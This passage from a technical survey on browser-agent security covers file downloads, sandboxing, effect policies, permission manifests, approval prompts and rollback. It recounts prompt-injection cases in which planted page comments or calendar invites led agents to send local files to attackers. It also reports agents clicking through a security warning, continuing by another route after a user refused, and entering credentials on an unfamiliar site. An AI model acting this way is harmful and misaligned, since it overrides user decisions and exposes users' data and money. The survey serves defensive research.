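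Missing labels are probably the most serious practical problem for SPIDES, because it treats any unlabelled element on a trusted site as *Trusted* and *Public*. If a shop forgets to label its reviews, SPIDES treats instructions in a stranger's review as the shop's own. Permitted Flow also lets a card number go anywhere if the shop hasn't labelled it. Zverev and colleagues compare labelling to adding accessibility information, which many sites already do, though often incompletely.

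A browser maker could combine the two approaches by applying an origin list everywhere and using element labels on the sites that provide them. The list would stop an agent working on the social network from reaching the user's bank, and the labels would stop it from putting the recovery address in the public profile.

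## Downloaded files and effects outside the web page

Request policies, origin lists and element labels apply to content in a page or travelling to or from a server. Once the browser saves a file, other programs can open it without sending a web request. Safeguards for files therefore have to work partly outside the browser, and CELLMATE's design does not include them.

### The path of a file

A file can cause harm at four points:

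1. **Save.** The browser writes the file to disk. This is usually harmless in itself, since a saved program does nothing until something runs it. The exception is an attack that also exploits a flaw in the browser. Ibrahim, Al Herami and colleagues (2020), in *Detection and Analysis of Drive-by Downloads and Malicious Websites*, describe programs that install themselves this way as soon as a user visits a page.
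2. **Read.** The harness extracts the file's text and gives it to the model. Instructions hidden in a PDF then reach the model just as instructions on a web page would. A malware scanner would probably pass such a file, because it contains no harmful code.
3. **Open.** Another program opens the file, or the operating system runs it. A program normally gets the permissions of the user account that started it, so it can read the user's documents and make its own network connections.
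4. **Upload.** The agent attaches the file to a form or pastes part of it into one. The file need not have come from the web, as with the secret key that an agent in *OSWorld 2.0* uploaded along with a project.

A request check can block a file that comes from a server and examine an upload made through the browser, but it can't detect what happens to files in between. If the agent compresses a tax return and uploads it under another name, the request may not show where the data came from. Data labels like those in SPIDES could keep track of the source if the harness extended them to files.

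| Safeguard | Save | Read | Open | Upload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request check | Can stop files from a server | No effect | No effect | Can stop uploads through the browser |
| Download block | Can stop it | Nothing to read | Nothing to open | No effect on files already on the disk |
| Quarantine folder | No effect | Can delay or stop it | Can delay or stop it | Can delay or stop it |
| Limits on file access | Can restrict where files go | Can stop it for protected files | Can limit the damage | Can stop it for protected files |
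| Virtual machine | Keeps the file off the user's own disk | No effect inside the machine | Can limit the damage | Needs network limits as well |

### Browser protections under automation

Ordinary browsers warn about dangerous sites and files, and they may ask the user before saving a download. Companies that manage their employees' browsers can also restrict or block downloads. But a prompt helps only if someone considers it, and a harness can configure Chromium to save every download to a chosen folder without asking.

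In autumn 2025, Ukani and colleagues tested whether eight browser agents kept Safe Browsing's warnings about dangerous sites. They asked each agent to open a harmless test page that Safe Browsing lists as dangerous. Claude Computer Use and Claude for Chrome showed the warning, which they inherited from the browsers they run in. ChatGPT Agent, Comet, Amazon Nova Act, Google's Project Mariner, Browserbase Director and Browser Use showed no warning. Perplexity had patched Comet by December 2025, while OpenAI dismissed the report. The test covered only warnings about sites, so it doesn't show how these products handle dangerous files.

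Keeping a warning is not enough if the agent can dismiss it. In another test, a site had a self-signed certificate, so no outside authority had confirmed the site's identity. The browser controlled by Browser Use displayed a warning, but the Claude Sonnet model clicked through it to finish the task. A harness should therefore stop when a warning about a file appears, or pass the warning to the user, rather than let the model click through it.

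A browser's name is also a poor guide to its protections. Browser Use opens the user's installed Chrome if there is one, but Ukani and colleagues found that its limits on cross-site tracking then matched the weaker ones in plain Chromium. Director was running a version of Chromium that was 16 major releases out of date and had 340 known vulnerabilities, though Browserbase has since updated it. Self-installing downloads are much more likely to work on an old browser.

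Techlicious reports Google's assurance that auto browse, Chrome's own agent, avoids known malware destinations and relies on Safe Browsing. Google Cloud says that an organisation's access and policy requirements already apply to employees who sign in to Chrome. An agent inside that browser should therefore follow the same download rules, though Ukani and colleagues did not test administrator rules. A rule tied to an employee's Chrome profile would not apply to a fresh profile or a browser on another company's server.

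### Blocking downloads altogether

The simplest protection is to keep files away from the agent. In the 2025 tests, six of the eight products did this by cancelling the download or blocking the agent's access to the file. Only Claude Computer Use and Browser Use could download files and work with them.

OpenAI applied the same rule to its Atlas browser. According to *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*, the agent could not download files, install extensions or access the computer's file system. The software developer Simon Willison quoted these limits in October 2025.

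OpenAI has since replaced Atlas. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gives August 9, 2026, as its end date and lists downloads among the features of the new ChatGPT desktop app. The app's built-in browser can start downloads and "may ask before saving", according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. An extension for work in the user's own Chrome may ask for permission to manage downloads and communicate with programs outside the browser, according to OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*.

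This change makes the agent more useful, since many office tasks involve files. It also replaces a fixed limit with permissions and prompts, which protect the user only if someone sets the permissions and answers the prompts carefully.

### Two agents that exposed local files

A web page normally receives a file from the user's disk only if the user selects it. But browsers can display local files at addresses that begin with `file://`. If a harness opens any address the model proposes, the agent can read files on the disk that the user never selected.

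Shapira and colleagues demonstrated this with Browser Use. They built a city guide website, posted a comment containing instructions for the agent, and asked the agent to summarise the page. The agent opened the computer's hosts file, which maps site names to network addresses, and sent its contents to a server they controlled. The attack worked because Browser Use ran on the user's machine with access to local files by default, and nothing stopped it from sending data to an unrelated site.

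A hosts file is rarely secret, but the same access could expose passwords or tax records. Attacks that stole files or made unauthorised social media posts succeeded in 80% to 100% of trials, with 20 trials for each combination of attack and model. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the researchers sometimes reworded an attack to make it work. Newer models may resist such comments better, but if an agent cannot open local files, their safety doesn't depend on the model's resistance.

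The second case involved a commercial product, Perplexity's Comet. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes how a malicious calendar invitation led Comet to read local files and send their contents to the researchers. The user had only asked for help with the invitation. By the time Comet produced safety warnings, the data had already left the computer. TechRepublic's *Perplexity AI Browser Flaw Could Let Calendar Invites Access Local Files* reports that Zenity's technology chief, Michael Bargury, blamed the lack of any restriction on the agent's access to the file system.

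According to VPNCentral's *Perplexity Comet flaw let a calendar invite steer the AI browser*, Zenity reported the problem on October 22, 2025, and Perplexity blocked the attack route through `file://` addresses before the details were published. Zenity sells security software for agents, so it has an interest in emphasising the danger, but Perplexity's fix supports the main finding. Both cases were demonstrations by researchers, not thefts from real users.

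Neither attack involved a download, so a ban on downloads would have left both files exposed. A rule against `file://` addresses would have stopped both attacks as carried out. But that rule blocks only one way to reach local files, so an agent that can attach files to forms or run commands needs limits on those tools too.

### Profiles, accounts and virtual machines

Containment limits what a downloaded file or a misled agent can reach. The lightest form is a **separate browser profile**, with its own cookies, history and saved passwords. This keeps the agent out of the user's existing logins, but a downloaded program that runs can still read everything the user's account can.

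Ukani and colleagues found that Nova Act and Browser Use had turned off encryption for passwords stored in the agent's own Chromium profile on Linux, which would make the passwords easier to steal. Browser Use removed the setting that disabled encryption, and Amazon added a warning to Nova Act's documentation.

A **separate user account** lets the operating system enforce limits on files. *RecreationWorld* (2026), a set of tasks in which agents rebuild existing applications, uses one on macOS to block the agent from the original source code and the tests. Another account owns those folders, and the agent's account can write only to its workspace and read a few shared images. Before each run, a probe run from the agent's account confirms that the protected folders are unreadable and the workspace is writable. This check is worth copying because one wrong folder permission can undo the protection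 without any visible sign.

Containers and similar tools can restrict file and network access, but they share the host's kernel, the central part of the operating system. A program that exploits a flaw in the kernel may escape. A **virtual machine** runs its own kernel, so it is generally harder to escape, and it can be discarded after use. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes coding agents that run each task in a separate cloud environment with its own copy of the files, so that one task cannot affect the next.

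*AgentWorm* (2026) compares two of these limits on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that works with a computer's files and programs. The attack wrote instructions into a file that the agent reads at the start of each session, then spread to other agents. Blocking program execution stopped the attack's harmful commands, but the agent could still write files, so the infection survived restarts and kept spreading. When all tools ran in a disposable container, no attack succeeded, because the changes never reached the host's disk. A rule against running downloads is therefore not enough to protect a browser agent if a download can alter its saved instructions or memory.

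*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) points out that a sandbox protects only against effects that pass through it. IronClaw, one of the four agents studied, runs tools in a restricted environment when it calls them directly, but not when it calls them through a separate tool server. NemoClaw puts the whole agent in a sandbox, which avoids most such gaps.

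Having to set up a sandbox is another obstacle. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a virtual machine for coding agents on macOS, reports anecdotally that most users of such agents run no sandbox. Home users of browser agents are unlikely to be more careful, so containment probably has to be built into the product.

### Quarantine and network limits

A quarantine folder holds new files until they pass a check. The agent cannot read the folder, and the operating system blocks anything in it from running. The check can compare each file with the user's request and with the harness's record of which tab produced it.

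Browser security researchers tried a similar idea long before browser agents existed. Ibrahim and colleagues describe BrowserGuard, which judged files by the circumstances of their download and refused to run suspicious ones. It raised no false alarms on 500 popular sites and blocked all ten malicious test pages, but Ibrahim and colleagues consider these samples too small for firm conclusions. BrowserGuard also worked only with Internet Explorer 7.

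Antivirus scans can be part of the check, but their results depend on timing. In an older test that Ibrahim and colleagues summarise, five products detected between 61% and 91% of newly collected malware. Thirty days later, after updates, they detected between 70% and 98% of the same samples. Those products are long out of date, but a scanner may still miss a malicious program on the day it appears, so a clean scan is a weak reason to run a file that nobody requested.

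Network limits can keep an opened file from sending data out. *RecreationWorld* runs its web tasks without internet access and relays only traffic to the local test site and the model. An agent browsing the open web needs internet access, but it can open downloaded files without it. The harness could run the browser in one environment, with network access but none of the user's files, and open downloads in another with no network access. A program inside a malicious document then couldn't send out any data it found, though the document's text could still mislead the model.

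### What a remote browser protects

A remote browser, such as ChatGPT Agent's, achieves this separation by running on the provider's servers. A program that runs there cannot read the user's disk, and a `file://` address opens files on the remote machine.

A remote browser does not protect the accounts a user logs in to through it. If the user logs in to a shop, the agent can spend money there just as it could from the user's own machine. Shapira and colleagues got OpenAI's Operator, which also ran remotely, to post an embarrassing comment from a logged-in account after the user had asked it to summarise a page "end-to-end". Without that wording, Operator was much more likely to ask first.

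Anything the user tells a remote agent is also exposed. In tests with an invented user, Ukani and colleagues asked Director only for the cheapest price, but it entered login credentials and a credit card number on an unfamiliar shoe site. Director also kept data from earlier sessions without telling users or letting them delete it. ChatGPT Agent kept cookies between sessions.

The protection for local files also ends when the user transfers a file from the service to their own computer. If the service offers the agent's downloads as a bundle, the user may receive a malicious program along with the document they wanted.

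### The unrequested program in the invoice example

Suppose the March invoice (*e*₄) is a PDF, and the script on offers.example saves its program (*e*₅) to the same folder. The table gives the likely result of each measure, but nobody has tested the measures on this example.

| Measure | The program, *e*₅ | The invoice, *e*₄ |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Browsing site warning | Stopped only if offers.example is on the list | Saved |
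| Block on all downloads | Blocked | Blocked |
| Rule that allows only PDFs | Blocked if the rule checks the contents as well as the name | Saved |
| Quarantine folder | Held, because it came from an unexpected tab | Released after the check |
| Disposable virtual machine | Saved inside the machine and deleted with it | Lost unless the harness copies it out |
| Remote browser | Saved on the provider's machine, if at all | Needs a transfer to the user |

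The quarantine folder suits this task best, because the user asked for one document and the harness can identify which tab each file came from. If the program had arrived in the billing tab under the name "March invoice", the harness could not have distinguished the two files by source and would have had to rely on the file type.

If something runs the program anyway, for instance because text on offers.example persuades the agent to open it, the virtual machine keeps the program from reaching the user's documents. But the browser in the same machine is logged in to shop.example, and the program may be able to steal that session and place orders. Opening downloads in a second machine with no logins and no network would prevent this. The harness should then copy only the invoice to the user's computer, because a user who receives both files may open the program.

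None of these measures affects the billing change (*e*₆), because that record is on the shop's server.

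## Setting rules for each effect, asking the user and undoing damage

A quarantine folder controls files and a request check controls requests. The click on "Download invoice" needs both, because the user wants the file but not the billing change. An *effect policy* combines such safeguards by giving each effect its own verdict:

π(*e*, *u*, *h*) ∈ {allow, block, ask, contain}

Here *e* is a member of *E*(*a*, *s*), *u* is the user's request, and *h* is the harness's record of the task so far. "Ask" holds the effect until the user decides. "Contain" lets the effect happen but confines it to a place where it can do little harm, such as a quarantine folder or a tab the model cannot read, until the harness has inspected it.

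The harness has to apply the policy to each effect as it becomes detectable, because most of a click's effects are unknown before the click. The policy therefore needs a default verdict for effects that no rule covers. The harness can block an effect, or ask the user about it, only if it can hold that effect back.

### A policy for the invoice click

| Kind of effect | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
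| Visit to another site in the billing tab | Allow track.example and files.example; ask about any other site | *e*₁ and *e*₂ go ahead |
| New window or tab | Allow none; block the first request and close the tab | The page on offers.example (*e*₃) never loads |
| Download | Contain one PDF from the billing tab; block every other file | The invoice (*e*₄) waits for a check; the harness cancels the program (*e*₅) if it appears at all |
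| Change to the account | Block any request known to change a setting; ask about other requests that submit data | The billing change (*e*₆) never reaches the shop |

The first rule allows the visit to be recorded in order to get the invoice. The last rule depends on a list of what the shop's requests do, like CELLMATE's sitemaps. Without such a list, the harness would hold the billing request and ask the user about it.

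In the form-button version of the example, one request carries both the invoice request and the billing change. Unless the harness can edit that request, it should apply the stricter verdict to both effects, even if that means the user gets no invoice.

### When a login looks like an unknown redirect

Suppose the session at shop.example has expired, and the agent has to click "Sign in" first. The shop's identity provider is login.example, which is not on the task's list of sites. Two sensible rules now conflict:

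- Allow redirects that are part of a login.
- Block redirects to sites that are not on the list.

If the second rule takes precedence, the agent can't log in. If the first rule does, the harness has to recognise a login from poor evidence. The button's label comes from the page, so an attacker can write "Sign in" on a button that leads to an imitation login page.

The harness can't rely on detecting a new session either. Zverev and colleagues point out that a session can begin when the agent submits a password, when a site accepts a token from a separate identity provider, or when subdomains share cookies. SPIDES avoids the problem by assuming that the user may be logged in on any trusted site.

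A narrower exception would work better. The policy can name each shop's provider in advance, allow the browser to go there from the shop, and require it to return to the shop afterwards. If the provider is unfamiliar, the harness can hold the redirect and show the user the provider's origin. Some logins would still cause trouble, because a provider may forward employees to their own company's login page.

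### Who can write the rules

Users know what they want from a task, but few could list the hosts an online shop needs. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a study of user-written rules, describes actions to its participants in everyday terms, such as "Read your recent bank transactions". Someone else has to translate rules written in such terms into origins, file types and requests.

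Browser makers can set defaults that suit most tasks, such as blocking unrequested windows, and companies can add rules for their employees. Site operators know best what their buttons and requests do. CELLMATE's ready-made policies draw on that knowledge, though some operators won't want to block side effects that earn them money.

### Permission manifests

Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, propose that sites publish rules for agents in a file called `agent-permissions.json`. The model is `robots.txt`, the file that lists which pages of a site search engines should leave alone. A site puts the new file at a standard address under `/.well-known/`, and individual pages can link to a different version. Besides basic information about itself, the file can contain three kinds of guidance:

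| Part | Example | How it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Resource rules | Agents may click the "Post" button at most ten times an hour | Program code checks each command before the browser carries it out |
| Action guidelines | Agents must not send direct messages to users, except site administrators | The model reads the text and may or may not follow it |
| API references | The address of an interface made for programs | The agent can use it instead of the web page |

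A resource rule names an interaction, such as clicking or following a link, and uses a CSS selector to specify the page elements it covers. It can also require human approval. Because code checks the rule, a forbidden click never reaches the page, even if the model attempts it.

Even so, these rules are action checks, which cover what an agent does to an element but not where a redirect leads or what type of file arrives. If an allowed click starts a script that submits a form, a rule against submitting forms probably won't stop it, because the harness never issued a submit command. An operator could compensate by requiring approval to click the button that starts the script.

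Marro and colleagues do not prescribe a way to enforce the manifest. An agent can ignore it, and a site can respond by blocking agents that do. Marro and colleagues have written a Python library that applies the rules and a tool that drafts a manifest from plain-language instructions. These programs show that the format is practical, but adoption depends on incentives, and they expect the manifest to suit shops and booking services better than sites that depend on advertising. They also warn that an attacker could put a prompt injection in the manifest's guidelines, so a harness should treat the file as untrusted.

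### Objections to relying on cooperation

Two months before that proposal, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, held a discussion of how sites and agents might cooperate. The minutes, W3C's *Agentic Browsing and the Web's Security Model* (2025), include several objections to schemes in which sites give agents hints:

- **Sites have their own interests.** A publisher that doesn't want agents to read its work could mark its articles as untrusted and its advertisements as trusted.
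- **Browsers can't tell honest hints from malicious ones.** A shop could mark the real price as unsafe and offer agents a "safe" button with a higher price.
- **Agents may ignore hints.** Sometimes they would have a good reason, as when an accessibility agent needs to read a field marked as sensitive to help its user.
- **Requests for a human can fail.** An agent may simply click "yes" when a site asks for confirmation. One participant also expected a bad outcome from any signal that lets a site summon the user.

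The last objection applies to the manifest's rule that requires human approval. A site could use the rule to interrupt users constantly, and the rule would be useless if the harness let the model answer instead.

Another participant defended hints, arguing that they help defenders more than attackers because an attacker needs to find only one piece of sensitive content and can do that without help, while a defender has to protect all of it. The same participant saw no problem with hints that steer agents away from content. A harness could therefore let a manifest tighten the user's policy but never loosen it. This would stop a site from granting itself permissions, though the shop in the second objection could still steer the agent away from the lower price.

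### The Verifiable Action Card

Asking the user helps only if the request describes what will happen. Many approval requests take their wording from the button's label or the model's summary, and an attacker can influence both. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank page with a "Save draft" button that transfers 5,000 to an attacker. If the browser asks whether the assistant may "Save draft", the user will probably agree.

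Their card takes its information from the form instead:

1. **Detect a commitment.** Program code checks whether the click or key press would submit or send something.
2. **Read the form.** The code records the form's real destination, along with any recipient, amount or file in its fields. It includes hidden fields.
3. **Compare with the user's request.** The card shows a warning if the user never mentioned the amount or an outside recipient, or if the task did not call for submitting anything.
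4. **Ask outside the page.** The card appears in the browser's own interface, where the page can't alter it, and "Deny" is the default.
5. **Check again.** As the request leaves, the code compares its recipient and amount with the approved values and cancels the action if they differ.

For the "Save draft" button, the card shows a transfer of 5,000 and the attacker's address.

Irshad and colleagues tested the card on 13 attacks and 11 ordinary tasks, each of which involved submitting something. The table combines results from five models.

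| Approval request | Successful attacks | Completed ordinary tasks | Requests per ordinary task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 80% | 0 |
| Based on the button's label | 72% | 77% | 1.00 |
| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% | 0.94 |

A program made these decisions in place of a real user. It refused every card that had a warning. When it received only the label, it refused if the label named an alarming action that the task had not mentioned. The zero is therefore good evidence that the card exposes these attacks, but it doesn't show how many people would heed the warnings.

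The tests were also fairly small, with 293 trials in total, most of them on two models. Irshad and colleagues give the number of scenarios as 24 in most places and ten in another. One attack changed the recipient after approval, and the final check caught it, but the researchers leave systematic tests of changing pages to future work.

### Effects the card cannot show

Under the published rules, a click counts as a commitment only if the button submits a form or is inside one. In the original invoice example, "Download invoice" is a scripted button, so if it is outside any form, the click goes ahead without showing the user a card.

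If the shop used a form button instead, the card would appear with shop.example as the destination. But the card records only certain values, such as a recipient, an amount or a file, so it would omit a hidden field that selects monthly billing. Listing every field would fix this but make the card longer.

Even a better card could not show a redirect's destination, the file that a server returns or a window that a script opens later, because these are unknown when the user decides. The final check happens too early to catch them, so a 307 redirect could still send the approved form data to a site that was not on the card. Irshad and colleagues also exclude leaks that happen when an agent merely opens an attacker's address.

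For some of these effects, the harness can prompt the user a second time. For example, a harness that uses `Fetch` can hold a redirect until the user decides whether the browser may continue to offers.example. The user then knows the real destination but has to make two decisions instead of one.

### How often the user has to decide

| Defence | Reported burden | Main reason for asking | Tasks measured |
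|---|---|---|---|
| INTACT | No request on 979 of 1,091 tasks | The agent acts on a third-party element | Plans for one landing page each, never carried out |
| SPIDES | 1.84 approvals per completed task | Untrusted content may have influenced an action, or private data may leak | 56 tasks on simulated sites |
| SOPGuard | 0.22 approvals per completed task | Data moves to another origin | The same 56 tasks |
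| Verifiable Action Card | 0.94 requests per ordinary task | The agent submits something | 11 tasks that all involve a submission |

INTACT's figure counts uninterrupted tasks, while the others count approvals or requests. Iqbal found that about 350 steps in INTACT's plans were on third-party elements. Asking the user about each one separately would mean roughly 0.32 requests per task. That rate still can't be compared with the 1.84 for the SPIDES tasks, because INTACT's plans end at the first page, while the SPIDES tasks run to completion and often span several sites.

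Some of INTACT's requests also seem avoidable. Of the 112 tasks with at least one request, 58 involved a cookie or consent dialog and 22 involved the site's own second domain, which INTACT misclassified as another company's.

SOPGuard asks for approval less often than SPIDES on the same tasks, partly because it ignores harmful actions within one site. Zverev and colleagues also compared the defences after adding enough approval requests to give them all the same guarantees. In that comparison, with a limit of eight approvals per task, SPIDES completed more tasks than SOPGuard on every model.

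A low number can also mean that a defence misses effects. The four defences would probably not ask the user about the original invoice click, although it changes a billing preference.

### Whether people read the requests

The clearest evidence comes from programming agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that people are careless.

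In a more direct test, described by the website Hyrax, testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic offers automatic review as an alternative to manual approval, so an independent test would be useful. People may also behave differently when an agent is spending their money.

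Poorly worded approval requests add to the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. Actions were approved automatically in 80 of these cases and the request was uninformative in 31, with some overlap. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. Similarly, approving "Click 'Download invoice'" authorises whatever the click triggers.

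Refusing a request may not stop the agent either. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a software practitioner described refusing several requests, but the agent continued by another route. A harness should therefore apply a refusal to the effect instead of the command. If the user refuses a visit to offers.example, the policy should block every route to that site for the rest of the task.

Asking fewer questions, and asking them earlier, may help. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they review. This suggests that they read plans more carefully than single commands, though they may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety. A participant in the W3C discussion proposed that users confirm access at the start of a task, with every other account logged out.

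Later requests could also include what has already happened. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes organising a request around the combined consequences of the agent's steps. The user could then see, for instance, that a second order of 49 dollars would bring the total to 98.

### What recovery can restore

Closing the offers.example tab removes the page from the screen, but the site still has a record of the visit. A harness can restore only what it controls. For changes elsewhere, it can at best make a second change that compensates for the first. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives the example of sending a cancellation after a mistaken notification. The paper's interface previews which steps a rollback would restore and marks those it can't compensate for, so users don't mistake "undo" for a complete reversal.

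| Effect | Possible recovery | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| *e*₁: visit to track.example | Delete the site's cookies | The server's record of the visit |
| *e*₃: new tab | Close it | The site's record, and any text the model has read |
| *e*₅: unrequested program | Delete the file | Any damage done if something ran it |
| *e*₆: billing change | Change the preference back | A charge or email that the change triggered |

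Undoing an action takes preparation before the click, because the action can destroy the information needed to reverse it. *CoAgent* (2026) therefore divides each tool into three parts. The first saves what a reversal would need, such as a copy of a database, the second performs the operation, and the third can restore the earlier state. Sent emails and payments can't be reversed this way, so the harness has to decide whether to allow them before the request is sent.

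A browser agent can't copy a shop's database, but it could read the billing settings before and after the task. Comparing the two readings would reveal the hidden change and provide the old value. The browser's Back button can't replace this comparison. *PrecogUI* (2026) uses Back to return to an earlier screen but doesn't claim that this reverses external effects.

Undoing a change can cause new damage if someone else has acted in the meantime. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) tested this with git, a program that records versions of code. Ordinarily, the undo command restored the earlier state. When another person had added a later version, it removed that version from the top of the history and left the agent's version in place. Checking for later versions prevented this mistake. Similarly, before changing the billing preference back, a harness should confirm that it still has the value the agent's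 click gave it.

Restoring the agent itself to an earlier point is also risky. According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), the agent may then generate a slightly different version of a request it has already sent, and the server may treat the new version as a separate request and take a second payment. To prevent this, the harness must keep its record of external effects through the rollback and reuse the recorded results. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offer any form of rollback.
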